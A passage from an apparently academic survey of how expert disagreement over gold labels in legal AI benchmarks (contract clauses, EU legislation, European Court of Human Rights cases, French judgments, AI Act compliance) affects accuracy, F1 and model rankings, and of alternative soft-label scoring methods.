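so about a third of such panels would label the clause fair. Two research teams that each recruited a panel would give the clause the same label only 54% of the time. A panel of seven would choose "unfair" 71% of the time, so larger panels make the label more stable. But a user who sees only the winning label can't tell a 4–3 vote from a unanimous one.

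### Adjudication

Adjudication is harmless if the senior lawyer only corrects mistakes. This can rarely be checked, but in their study of EU legislation, van Dijck and colleagues measured agreement again after one of the researchers had arbitrated the labels the students had reviewed. The arbiter was supposed to correct only labels that departed from the guidelines, so that genuine disagreements would remain. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for six categories.

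| Category | First labels | After the students' review | After the arbiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Van Dijck and colleagues found the final agreement suspiciously high and concluded that the arbiter had probably applied his own interpretation of the guidelines. Their counts for powers support this. After reviewing their own work, the three students had marked 18, 24 and 29 powers. The arbiter's corrections reduced these to 9, 16 and 20, a drop of eight or nine for each student. All three may have misread the guidelines in the same way, but it seems at least as likely that the arbiter had a narrower idea of what a power is.

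After his corrections, some disagreements remained that the researchers considered open. One provision says that inspectors "shall be empowered" to contact people taking part in a clinical trial. This might give the inspectors a right, which the guidelines define as an inherent entitlement, or a permission, which someone can revoke. Another provision says that closing a funding programme must not prejudice the European Commission's right to make financial corrections later. The students disagreed on whether to label that right separately or treat it as part of the prohibition. A benchmark needs a single answer in each case, even though choosing one would not correct a mistake.

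Koref and colleagues required their arbiter, a specialist in legal argumentation, to choose the type of argument in each paragraph from the labels the annotators had proposed, so at least two people approved every final label. When the annotators disagreed about whether a decision as a whole was formalistic, meaning that it kept closely to the text of the rules, they first had to discuss the disagreement and propose a solution with reasons. The arbiter could overrule that solution even if they had agreed on it.

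Agreement varied widely by type of argument. In the two parts of the project, alpha was 0.95 and 0.94 for arguments from case law, but only 0.20 and 0.21 for arguments from practical consequences. Koref and colleagues say that most disagreements had good reasons for either label and that clear mistakes were rare, so their arbiter must mostly have been choosing between defensible answers. Koref and colleagues kept the categories with low agreement, partly because an expert had reviewed them, but such a review can't make the concept of a practical consequence clearer.

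### Discussion and tighter guidelines

A label is reliable if independent annotators, or the same annotator on another day, would choose it too, and correct if the law supports it. Careful discussion and detailed guidelines can improve both reliability and correctness, but they can also improve reliability alone.

If van Dijck and colleagues had added a rule that "Member States shall establish" always creates an obligation and never a power, agreement on powers would probably have risen, but the students would have learned nothing about the law. Another team could have adopted the opposite rule and reached the same agreement with the opposite labels. Braun and Matthes made this kind of choice with their consumer-friendly rule for German contracts. Their rule is reasonable for a consumer protection tool, but a model that labels a doubtful clause in the seller's favour breaks a labelling convention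 and may not be making an error of law.

Van Dijck and colleagues hid the students' labels from each other during the review so that nobody would anchor on someone else's answer or defer to a dominant member of the group. Agreement still rose in most categories, which suggests that many of the first disagreements were oversights that a second look could fix. When students kept their answers, the disagreement was more likely to be genuine.

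Better guidelines may also have little effect. For their weakest categories, Koref and colleagues tried repeated revisions, sharper definitions, merged labels, more examples and flowcharts, but these brought only modest gains. They concluded that the problem lay in the concepts of legal theory, which are clear in textbook examples but contentious when applied to real decisions.

### Three contract datasets

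The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, helped to build three contract datasets that handle disagreement differently. In the earliest, *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues), law students marked 41 kinds of clause in 510 contracts. The students trained for 70 to 100 hours and followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three other annotators checked each label. Checking is a weaker test of agreement than labelling afresh, because a reviewer may accept a defensible label that they probably would not have chosen.

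But most questions in CUAD, such as whether a contract names its governing law, leave little room for opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out assessing how risky a clause is, which depends on the client's industry, priorities and tolerance for risk. Detailed rules do little harm in a task like this, because there are rarely good legal arguments for more than one answer.

*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) contains questions about the meaning of clauses in 152 merger agreements, for example whether an event "would" or "could" reasonably be expected to harm the target company. Teams of three law students agreed on each answer or, if they couldn't, referred it to an experienced lawyer. An experienced lawyer also reviewed every answer. Each team recorded only one answer per question, and the researchers didn't keep the records needed to calculate agreement. The reviewing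 lawyers estimated that they agreed with about 80% of the students' original answers, before any corrections.

The researchers later asked a lawyer from outside the project to answer questions on ten of the contracts, in one of the hardest categories. The lawyer differed from the gold label on only 3 of 440 answers. This is good evidence that the labels are sound, and stronger evidence than a kappa between two students would have been. After discussing the three differences with the annotation team, the lawyer accepted the gold label each time. The team may have been right, but the lawyer's acceptance was not independent, because the people who wrote the answers had argued for them.

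*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the three, covers the more subjective question of how useful a clause would be to a lawyer drafting a similar one. Two experienced lawyers and a student rated clauses from 1 to 5 stars. The paper reports a disagreement rate of 21%, counting ratings that were far apart or that differed on whether the clause was relevant. A panel of three to six lawyers reviewed these cases and adjusted the scores until they were within two points of each other. The final score is the average of the three ratings.

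An average keeps more information than a vote, and a score of 4.67 shows that the raters were not unanimous. But ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 4, and the panel had moved the most divided ratings closer together before they were averaged. More than 123,000 of the 126,659 items are irrelevant clauses that the researchers added from other categories without rating them individually, so the disagreement is concentrated in the roughly 3,500 clauses that lawyers and students rated.

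### Dropping disputed items

Some researchers remove contested questions and keep only those with a clear answer. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CROSSLEX* for a benchmark that asks how the same facts would be decided under the law of China, California and Germany. In one item, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may need a guardian's ratification in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

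A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers filtered out any with more than one defensible answer. Three other models then answered each question without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept an item only if all three models agreed on the answer and cited matching legal sources. Two reviewers with legal training independently checked each remaining item, and the researchers resolved their disagreements by going back to the official texts. The final benchmark has 6,149 items.

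The human review makes it unlikely that many labels are plainly wrong. The earlier filter is more questionable. Models can disagree on an item because the law is unsettled, or because the law is clear but difficult enough that one model gets it wrong. Dropping the clear but difficult items makes the test easier for models that resemble the three used as filters, and the models Yang and colleagues tested include newer releases from the same three companies. The tested models still struggled to cite the right sources across the three legal systems, so the filter didn't make the benchmark trivial.

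A high score on such a benchmark is evidence that a model can apply settled law, but not that it can handle contested questions, however carefully lawyers checked the answers. A developer who wants a model to advise on doubtful clauses would need a different test.

### Official decisions and unknown outcomes

A court decision can supply a single authoritative label where annotators disagree, but whether a court rules at all, and which court rules last, depends on choices that have little to do with the legal merits. If a platform settles with a consumer over its termination clause, no court rules on the clause. If the consumer loses and can't afford an appeal, the first judgment becomes final, although a higher court might have reversed it.

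Steging and Zbiegień use the term label indeterminacy for cases where someone's intervention, or the lack of one, affected the outcome, so nobody can know what the label would otherwise have been. In one of their examples, a judge denies bail and keeps a defendant in custody, so nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. A model trained on such records may learn to copy past detention decisions instead of predicting who will return.

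Even if Dworkin is right that every legal case has a single answer, the record of a settled case doesn't contain it. If researchers leave settled cases out, they face a separate problem, selection bias, when the remaining cases are unrepresentative.

Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of such labels matters, using cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights. Their data had 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 from the Grand Chamber, whose decisions are final. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and the Chambers' decisions as uncertain, and compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, including leaving them out. For each, they trained a model seven times, on different balanced selections of cases decided before 2015, to predict from the facts of a case whether the Court had found a violation. They tested the models on later cases,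 34 from the Grand Chamber and 871 from Chambers.

The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure how closely predictions match the labels, counting both false positives and false negatives. They are multiplied by 100, so they range from −100 to 100, and guessing scores about 0. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the seven training runs.

| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | What it assumes | Grand Chamber test | Chamber test |
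| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the Chamber's decision | The Grand Chamber would have agreed | −4.7 (6.1) | 14.4 (2.6) |
| Leave them out | Cases reach the Grand Chamber at random | 18.7 (20.0) | 0.1 (3.0) |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | Any case could have gone up, and the data show why some did | 23.1 (17.4) | 1.2 (6.8) |
| Copy the decision in the most similar Grand Chamber case | Similar texts mean similar legal outcomes | 5.5 (11.0) | 9.1 (6.6) |
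| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | Conflicting votes are equally valid | −5.9 (14.7) | 16.2 (4.4) |
| Average the votes | An average opinion means something in law | 1.9 (17.3) | 14.5 (3.9) |
| Violation if any judge found one | The judges who found a violation are right | 1.4 (19.2) | 11.6 (5.5) |
| No violation if any judge found none | The judges who found no violation are right | 3.9 (16.6) | 14.4 (3.1) |
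| Keep only unanimous cases | Unanimous judges are right | 1.3 (13.4) | 15.2 (3.7) |

Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases did best on the Grand Chamber test but no better than guessing on the Chamber test. Most of the other models did the reverse. Keeping the Chamber's decision, which is the usual practice in research on predicting judgments, gave a score slightly below zero on the Grand Chamber test.

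The Grand Chamber results are too uncertain to rank the methods. With only 34 test cases, chance can easily move a score by 17 points in either direction, so even the best score of 23.1 is not clearly better than guessing. The standard deviations are about as large as the best scores, or larger. On the 871 Chamber cases, the scores between 9 and 16 are probably better than guessing, but they measure agreement with labels that the experiment treats as uncertain.

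The two groups of cases also differ in ways unrelated to the labels. Grand Chamber cases were on average more than twice as long as Chamber cases, and fewer than half fit into the model without being shortened. In the training years, the Grand Chamber found a violation in 63% of its cases, compared with 87% for Chambers. A model trained on one group may therefore do better on that group simply because the cases look alike.

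The labelling method can greatly change the prediction for an individual case. For one Chamber case, the average prediction was 0.93, close to a certain violation, when one judge's vote for a violation was enough to label a training case that way. It was 0.02 when Steging and Zbiegień trained only on unanimous Chamber cases. Predictions for another case also differed by 0.91 between two methods. One of the two cases had a single dissenting vote, and the researchers found nothing in either case to explain the difference. Two cases are too few to show how often the choice of method matters this much. The researchers don't recommend any of the nine methods because none of the underlying assumptions can be verified.

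Benchmarks that use final rulings avoid part of the problem. Judgments of Italy's Constitutional Court cannot be appealed, so the labels in *Clash-of-Leges* don't depend on whether the losing side appealed. The labels still depend on which disputes reached the Court and the year it decided them.

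## What disputed labels do to accuracy and F1

Suppose a model gives a legally defensible answer to every question in a benchmark. On clear items only one answer is defensible, so it always matches the gold label. On contested items it may not. If contested items make up a share d of the benchmark, and the model matches the label on a share p of them, then

accuracy = (1 − d) + d × p = 1 − d(1 − p)

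A model that makes no legal errors but matches the labels on only half of the contested items scores 95% accuracy when 10% of items are contested. It scores 88% when 24% are contested, which is the share of clauses on which the two German consumer lawyers first disagreed.

The share of disputed labels that a model matches, p, depends on how the researchers chose the labels. If 60% of consumer lawyers would call each clause unfair and the label is the majority vote of three of them, a model that always answers "unfair" would match 65% of the labels, and one that answers like a randomly chosen lawyer would match 53%. But many labels follow a fixed policy. The annotators of AGB-DE chose the more consumer-friendly reading when in doubt, so a model that does the same would have a p near 1, and a model that favors businesses when in doubt would have a p near 0. Testing on more clauses of the same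 kind wouldn't close the gap between these two models.

If a model answers a share c of the clear items correctly, its accuracy is (1 − d) × c + d × p, where d is the share of items that are contested and p is the share of contested labels the model matches. Suppose 30% of the items are contested. A model that gets every clear item right and matches half of the contested labels scores 85%. A model that gets 90% of the clear items right, but has learned the annotators' habits and matches 90% of the contested labels, scores 90%. The second model ranks higher even though it makes more mistakes on the clear items.

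### How a labelling rule can reverse a ranking

F1 can change much more than accuracy when disputed labels change. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clauses, 70 are clearly unfair, 30 are borderline and 900 are clearly fair. Model A flags the clearly unfair and borderline clauses, and model B flags only the clearly unfair ones. Only the clearly unfair clauses are positive under a strict gold label, but the borderline clauses are also positive under a lenient one.

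| | F1, strict label | F1, lenient label | Accuracy, strict label | Accuracy, lenient label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, flags 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Model B, flags 70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 100% | 97% |

Under the strict label, A has a recall of 1 but a precision of 70/100, so its F1 is 2 × 0.70 / 1.70 ≈ 0.82. Under the lenient label, B has a precision of 1 but a recall of 70/100, so its F1 is the same. The 30 borderline clauses are 3% of the collection, so they lower accuracy by at most three percentage points. They affect F1 more because it does not count the 900 clauses that both models correctly left unflagged, and they make up 30 of the remaining 100.

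If an adjudicator marked 15 of the 30 borderline clauses unfair, A's F1 would be 0.92 and B's 0.90. Now suppose model C misses 7 of the clearly unfair clauses, flags 12 clearly fair ones, and flags none of the borderline ones. Under the strict label its F1 is 0.87, higher than A's, although C has made 19 mistakes on clear-cut clauses and A has made none.

*CLAUDETTE* counts potentially unfair clauses as unfair, and they make up at least 305 of the 1,137 clauses it labels unfair. A model that found every clearly unfair clause and flagged nothing else would therefore have a recall of at most 73% and an F1 of at most 0.85, counting by clause. That limit is only slightly above the best system's F1 of 0.81 in 2018.

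Rankings have also shifted in this way outside law. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests of whether small language models respond safely, in which a response can receive an ambiguous score of 0.5. When the researchers counted those scores differently or left them out, the order of the models changed substantially on three collections with many ambiguous scores but was fairly stable on a collection with few.

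### Unnamed articles in French judgments

Courts sometimes apply an article of a statute without naming it, so a lawyer can't find the passage by searching for the article's number. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for detecting such passages in the decisions of French first-instance civil courts. Each item pairs a passage of about 50 words with an article of the Civil Code, and the model must predict whether the court applied the article's rule. In one passage, the court applied article 2274, which presumes good faith, when it held that a growing rent debt was not enough to establish the debtor's bad faith.

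The researchers selected difficult items on purpose. A search model trained on explicit citations proposed 40,566 pairs, and OpenAI's o3, instructed to answer NO if in doubt, answered YES to 4,206 of them. One of the legally trained researchers picked 1,015 of these, covering 418 articles. The benchmark therefore contains only items that o3 accepted, and models that reason like o3 are at a disadvantage because o3 was wrong, by the experts' final judgment, on every item labeled "no".

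Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, did the labelling. Annotators A1 and A2 each judged all the pairs.

| | A2: yes | A2: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1: yes | 425 | 83 |
| A1: no | 256 | 251 |

The first two annotators agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa was 0.33. A third annotator, A3, decided the 339 disputed pairs and answered "no" to 314 of them. The final labels are 450 "yes" and 565 "no".

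Much of the disagreement comes from how o3 selected the pairs. The same annotators also judged 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and A1 and A2 disagreed on only two of them. If these samples were representative, about 5% of the original 40,566 pairs would be disputed, instead of a third. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose both samples to cover many articles.

Some disputes are real differences of legal opinion. In one passage, the court held that a copy of a credit agreement was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. A2 thought the court was applying that article. A1 and A3 answered "no" because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. In 147 of the disputed pairs, A3 thought the passage only described facts or reported a party's argument. The line between stating facts and applying a rule to them is hard to draw, and Floro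 and colleagues compare these cases with Hart's penumbra. They say their data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Their best system, which combined four language models and a classifier trained on the labels, had an F1 of 0.70 and an accuracy of 77%. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of its 66 false positives. Floro and colleagues conclude that models fail where experts disagree, but the pattern in their counts is more complicated. The accuracy figures in this table are calculated from those counts.

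| | Pairs | Labelled "no" | False positives | Labelled "yes" | Misses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 and A2 agreed | 676 | 251 | 21 | 425 | 161 | 73% |
| A1 and A2 disagreed | 339 | 314 | 45 | 25 | 11 | 83% |

About two-thirds of the 66 false positives fell on disputed pairs. More than half of the pairs labelled "no" were disputed, so about 37 would have fallen there by chance. The excess is therefore real but smaller than the two-thirds figure suggests. The system wrongly flagged 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. Seven of the nine single classifiers tested showed a significant difference in the same direction, which differences in length and shared vocabulary did not explain.

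Most of the system's errors, 182 of 238, were on pairs that A1 and A2 had agreed about. These included 161 passages in which both thought the court had applied the article but the system missed it. The system's accuracy was higher on the disputed pairs, but this doesn't show skill. A program that always answered "no" would get 93% of those pairs right, because A3 nearly always answered "no".

### Scoring the annotators as if they were models

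The published counts are enough to calculate how each annotator would score against the final label. A1 and A2 both match the label on the 676 pairs where they agreed. On the 339 disputed pairs, A3 sided with A1 249 times and with A2 90 times.

| | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A1 | 91% | 0.91 |
| Annotator A2 | 75% | 0.78 |
| Best system | 77% | 0.70 |

The accuracy formula gives the same figures. With d = 0.334, a match on 73.5% of the disputed pairs gives 91%, and a match on 26.5% gives 75%. A trained lawyer who labelled the whole dataset therefore has lower accuracy than the system. Both annotators' accuracies are inflated, because the labels were built from their own answers. Neither can be marked wrong on a pair where they agreed, even if a third lawyer would have disagreed with both. Since every disputed pair is a match for one annotator and a mismatch for the other,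 their accuracies average 83% whatever A3 decides. A lawyer who didn't help make the labels would probably score below that average.

A2 and the system have almost the same accuracy, but their scores mean different things. All of A2's mismatches are on pairs where another expert took the opposite view, while three-quarters of the system's are on pairs where the experts agreed.

Floro and colleagues also prompted ten open models, released in 2024 and 2025, without training them on the labels. They scored each model separately against the final label, A1's answers and A2's answers. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

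| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Against final label | Against A1 | Against A2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22% | 65% | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66% | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 84% | 55% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 49% | 54% | 69% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 100% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

LLaMA-3.1-8B has the highest accuracy of the ten models against the final label and the lowest against A2. Gemma is near the bottom against the final label but has the highest accuracy against A2. The same reversal occurs in the invented example, and the cause is similar. A2 answered "yes" to 67% of the pairs, while the final label is "yes" for 44%, so models that often answer "yes" do well against A2.

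The Matthews correlation, which gives little credit for guessing the most common answer, was much steadier. Qwen-2.5-32B came first against all three sets of answers, and the same three models came last each time. Some of the instability therefore comes from using accuracy.

Floro and colleagues then ranked the pairs instead of asking for a verdict on each one. The ranking didn't use the labels. It combined how many of four models had answered "yes" with how closely the wording of the passage matched the article. Of the top 200 pairs, 151 were labelled "yes", a precision of 76%, compared with 44% for a random selection. These 151 are only 34% of all the positive pairs, but a lawyer looking for examples of how courts apply an article would read each passage anyway and lose little time on a doubtful one. Of the 49 false positives, 29 were on disputed pairs, where either A1 or A2 had answered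 "yes". Because o3 had already filtered the pairs, precision might be lower in a search through unfiltered judgments.

### AIReg-Bench: a model closer to the experts than they are to each other

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. GPT-4.1 mini wrote its 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or screening job applicants. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act. Three people from a group of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

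One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Its developers trained it mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The developers' main remedy is a warning in the documentation. The experts rated the system's compliance with the article on data quality 2, 3 and 3. The expert who gave it a 2 found the justifications unreasonable but didn't give it a 1 because the article has few bright-line requirements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave it a 3.

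Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was 0.651, just below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Marino and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of legal judgments and the newness of the Act, which courts had not yet interpreted. Differences in the annotators' personal severity also lowered agreement. Two annotators had strong biases in opposite directions, and without them alpha would be 0.786. The scores for one credit-scoring excerpt were 1, 5 and 5.

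Marino and colleagues used the median of the three scores as the gold label. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with this median was 0.863 by weighted kappa. The model matched the median on 60% of the 120 excerpts and was within one point of it on all but 7. For the credit-scoring excerpt the median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would receive the largest possible penalty, although one of the three experts gave that answer.

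The alpha of 0.651 and the weighted kappa of 0.863 measure different things, so they don't show that Gemini agrees with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. Alpha compares individual experts, including their differences in severity and their lapses. The weighted kappa compares Gemini with the experts' median score, which removes much of both, since one unusually harsh score rarely changes a median. The quadratic weighting of kappa also matters, because a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one, and most of Gemini's misses were by one point. Marino and colleagues do not say how they weighted alpha.

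A rough calculation shows how much the median alone could explain. It assumes that each expert's score is a shared judgment plus an independent personal error, and it treats 0.65 as the correlation between two experts. A fourth expert of the same quality would then have a correlation of about 0.74 with the average of the other three, and someone who always gave the shared judgment would reach 0.92. These numbers are only a guide, because a median is not an average and a weighted kappa is not a correlation. But they suggest that a human could score well above 0.65 on Gemini's test, and that Gemini's 0.863 is still a strong result.

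Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using a test proposed by Calderon and colleagues in 2025. It sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the others. On the 60 excerpts tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three annotators. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could not replace any.

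Agreement coefficients also depend on the spread of the scores, and a wide spread makes high coefficients easier to reach. Marino and colleagues designed the excerpts to vary in compliance, and the experts used the whole scale, giving 56 scores of 1 and 111 scores of 5. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), by contrast, three annotators judged whether models' analyses of human-rights cases contained certain steps of reasoning. They agreed exactly 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14 because nearly all the answers were the same. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement along with the coefficient.

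The ranking changes again when Marino and colleagues turn the scale into a yes-or-no label, counting scores of 4 and 5 as compliant, and calculate F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, came first with 0.913, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.911, although Flash matched the median score exactly on only 42% of the excerpts and had a weighted kappa of 0.729. Confusing a 1 with a 3 doesn't lower F1, but confusing a 3 with a 4 does, even though the legal difference may be smaller.

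### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. If this were true of law, low agreement would excuse a low score, and a score above human agreement would look like either a mistake or superhuman legal skill.

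A model can agree with each of two lawyers more often than they agree with each other. For example, if 100 clauses are ranked from most to least one-sided, and a strict lawyer flags the first 40 while a tolerant one flags the first 20, the lawyers agree on 80 clauses. A model that flags the first 30 agrees with each lawyer on 90. It does so because its threshold lies between theirs, even though it knows no more law than they do.

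Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this with simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items with some random variation, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the model's average F1 against each annotator was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. When the researchers gave the annotators different thresholds, the model learned one in between, and its advantage over them grew. The model lost this advantage in some simulations where the annotators relied on information it never received. Many legal benchmarks also give the model less information than the annotators had, including *CLAUDETTE*, which gives it single sentences.

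A model can also exceed human agreement without any skill. In the French study, A1 matched A2's answers 66.6% of the time, while Gemma matched them 69% of the time, mostly by answering "yes" to nearly every question. The Matthews correlation with A2, calculated from the study's table, is 0.35 for A1 and 0.17 for Gemma. A score above human agreement may therefore mean that the model's answers fall between those of the experts, that it is more consistent than they are, that it has learned the dataset's conventions, or that the measure rewards a common answer. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model is a better judge of the law than a lawyer.

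Accuracy has a ceiling if the gold label is the answer of one expert chosen at random. The best strategy is to choose the most popular answer to each item, so the highest possible accuracy is the average share of experts who gave that answer (Inoshita, 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*). If experts are unanimous on 70% of the items and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%.

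The accuracy ceiling that disputed labels impose is hard to estimate. For texts labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people each, Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error rate at 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Legal datasets seldom have more annotators than that. Estimating the ceiling from the same answers used to score the model makes the estimate less reliable, because it then fits the annotators' mistakes as well as their views. Inoshita avoids this by dividing the annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring the model. If one adjudicator or one set of guidelines fixes the label, the ceiling no longer applies, since a model that learned the adjudicator's habits could score 100%.

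### The case for single labels

Floro and colleagues measured disagreement but still defend using a gold label because cases need to be decided, and a judge can't rule that a clause is 60% unfair. This is a good reason to use a court's decision as the label when the task is to predict that court's rulings, as in *Clash-of-Leges*, but a weaker reason to adopt an annotator's view. A judgment binds the parties even if other judges would have ruled differently, whereas annotator A3's decision on article 1361 binds nobody, and a lawyer who disagrees with it hasn't misjudged what a court will do.

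Another defence is that disputed labels rarely change the result when one model is much better than another. The accuracy formula supports this within limits. Contested items can create a gap of at most d between two models, so if 10% of the items are contested, a gap of more than ten points must partly reflect clear items. In the French benchmark, a third of the items are in dispute and the nine trained single classifiers scored between 69% and 74%, so the differences between them could easily depend on the adjudicator. F1 is much more sensitive to disputed labels, and in the invented example 3% of the clauses moved it by 18 points.

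The same limits appear in a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels in the benchmark's development set are wrong, and finds that at this rate the ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. Faulty labels differ from contested ones, but they affect a ranking in the same way if they happen to favour one system.

Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024) makes the strongest technical argument for single labels. It proves that, on a fixed budget, labelling more items once is better than collecting several labels per item and taking a vote, if the aim is to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. This supports Braun and Matthes's choice to have one lawyer label each clause. But the theorem is about noisy labels, and although noise averages out over many items, the effect of a consistent labelling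 policy does not. Suppose model B scores higher when borderline clauses are labelled strictly, and model A scores higher when they are labelled leniently. Labelling ten times as many clauses under either policy would only make that policy's winner more certain.

Scoring against a single label still reveals errors on clear items, and these errors are common. The best French system missed 161 passages on which both annotators agreed. In one of its undisputed false positives, the court quoted a commercial lease that copied the wording of article 606 on major repairs, and the system mistook the quotation for an application of the Code. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a model classified segments of privacy policies that three law students had labelled. It was right on only 81.3% of the segments where the students were unanimous and 57.7% of those where they split.

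This argument works only if researchers can tell which items are clear, and a single label doesn't record that. Agreement between two annotators is an imperfect guide, because two randomly chosen lawyers would give the same answer 52% of the time on a clause that splits the profession 60 to 40. Clear items may also have wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to flag suspicious items in general benchmarks, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts corrected 211 labels in a test of word meanings. With the corrected labels, 190 of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had been marked wrong were marked right, and 5 that had been marked right were marked wrong.

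Single labels also become harder to defend as models improve. In one test, GPT-3.5 flagged more than three-quarters of the valid German clauses, which disagreement among lawyers could not plausibly explain. But when a model gets nearly every clear item right, c is close to 1, and almost all of its remaining mismatches are on contested or mislabelled items. Two such models can differ in score mainly because one's answers match the annotators' preferences more often.

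## Scoring against a range of expert answers

A benchmark can keep its questions and change how it scores answers. Suppose seven lawyers read a clause that lets a platform close an account after 30 days' notice, for any of several listed reasons. Four call it unfair and three call it fair. A majority label would be "unfair", which leaves out the three dissenting votes. Instead, researchers could score a model against the vote shares, accept any answer that a qualified lawyer gave, or add "contested" as a possible answer. They could also ask the model to predict how each lawyer voted, or report its results on agreed and disputed clauses separately.

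Some of these scores need a probability from the model as well as a verdict. Researchers can run the model many times and count how often it gives each answer, ask it for a percentage, or read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The table shows the scores of three invented models on the clause.

| Score for this clause | Model 95% sure of "unfair" | Model 60% sure of "unfair" | Model 95% sure of "fair" |
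| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the majority label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance from the vote shares (0 is best) | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Cross-entropy against the vote shares (0.683 is best) | 1.313 | 0.685 | 1.734 |
| Match with any lawyer's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match with the label "contested" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error in predicting each lawyer's vote (0 is best) | 0.43 | 0.49 on average | 0.57 |

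The "contested" score assumes that a model answers "contested" unless it is at least 80% sure. The vote-prediction error assumes that the two confident models each predict the same vote for all seven lawyers, while the hedged model assigns four "unfair" votes and three "fair" votes at random.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of experts behind each answer, here 0.57 for "unfair" and 0.43 for "fair". The Manhattan distance is the sum of the gaps between these shares and the model's probabilities. For the model that is 95% sure of "unfair", the distance is |0.95 − 0.57| + |0.05 − 0.43| = 0.76. Scoring against the majority label gives the two confident models opposite scores, but both are far from the lawyers' split.

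Subtracting half the distance from 1 gives the overlap between the two distributions, a score where higher is better. The three models score 0.62, 0.97 and 0.48. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a "soft accuracy" of this kind, built on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a class to some degree. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) also base their metrics on fuzzy sets in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*.

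Cross-entropy multiplies each vote share by the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that answer and adds the results:

0.57 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.43 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 1.31

Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists cross-entropy among its soft metrics, but the scores are awkward to interpret. A model that reproduces the lawyers' split exactly scores 0.683 on this clause and 0 on a unanimous one, so an average partly reflects how much the experts disagreed. A model that gives zero probability to an answer that even one lawyer chose gets an infinitely bad score.

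*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third in a series of competitions on learning from disagreement. The organisers dropped cross-entropy for this kind of reason and used the Manhattan distance for categories and the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the model's probability would have to move along the scale to match the experts. If every lawyer gives a clause a 3 on the *CLAUDETTE* scale, a model that is certain of a 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a model that is certain of a 1 has a distance of 2. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

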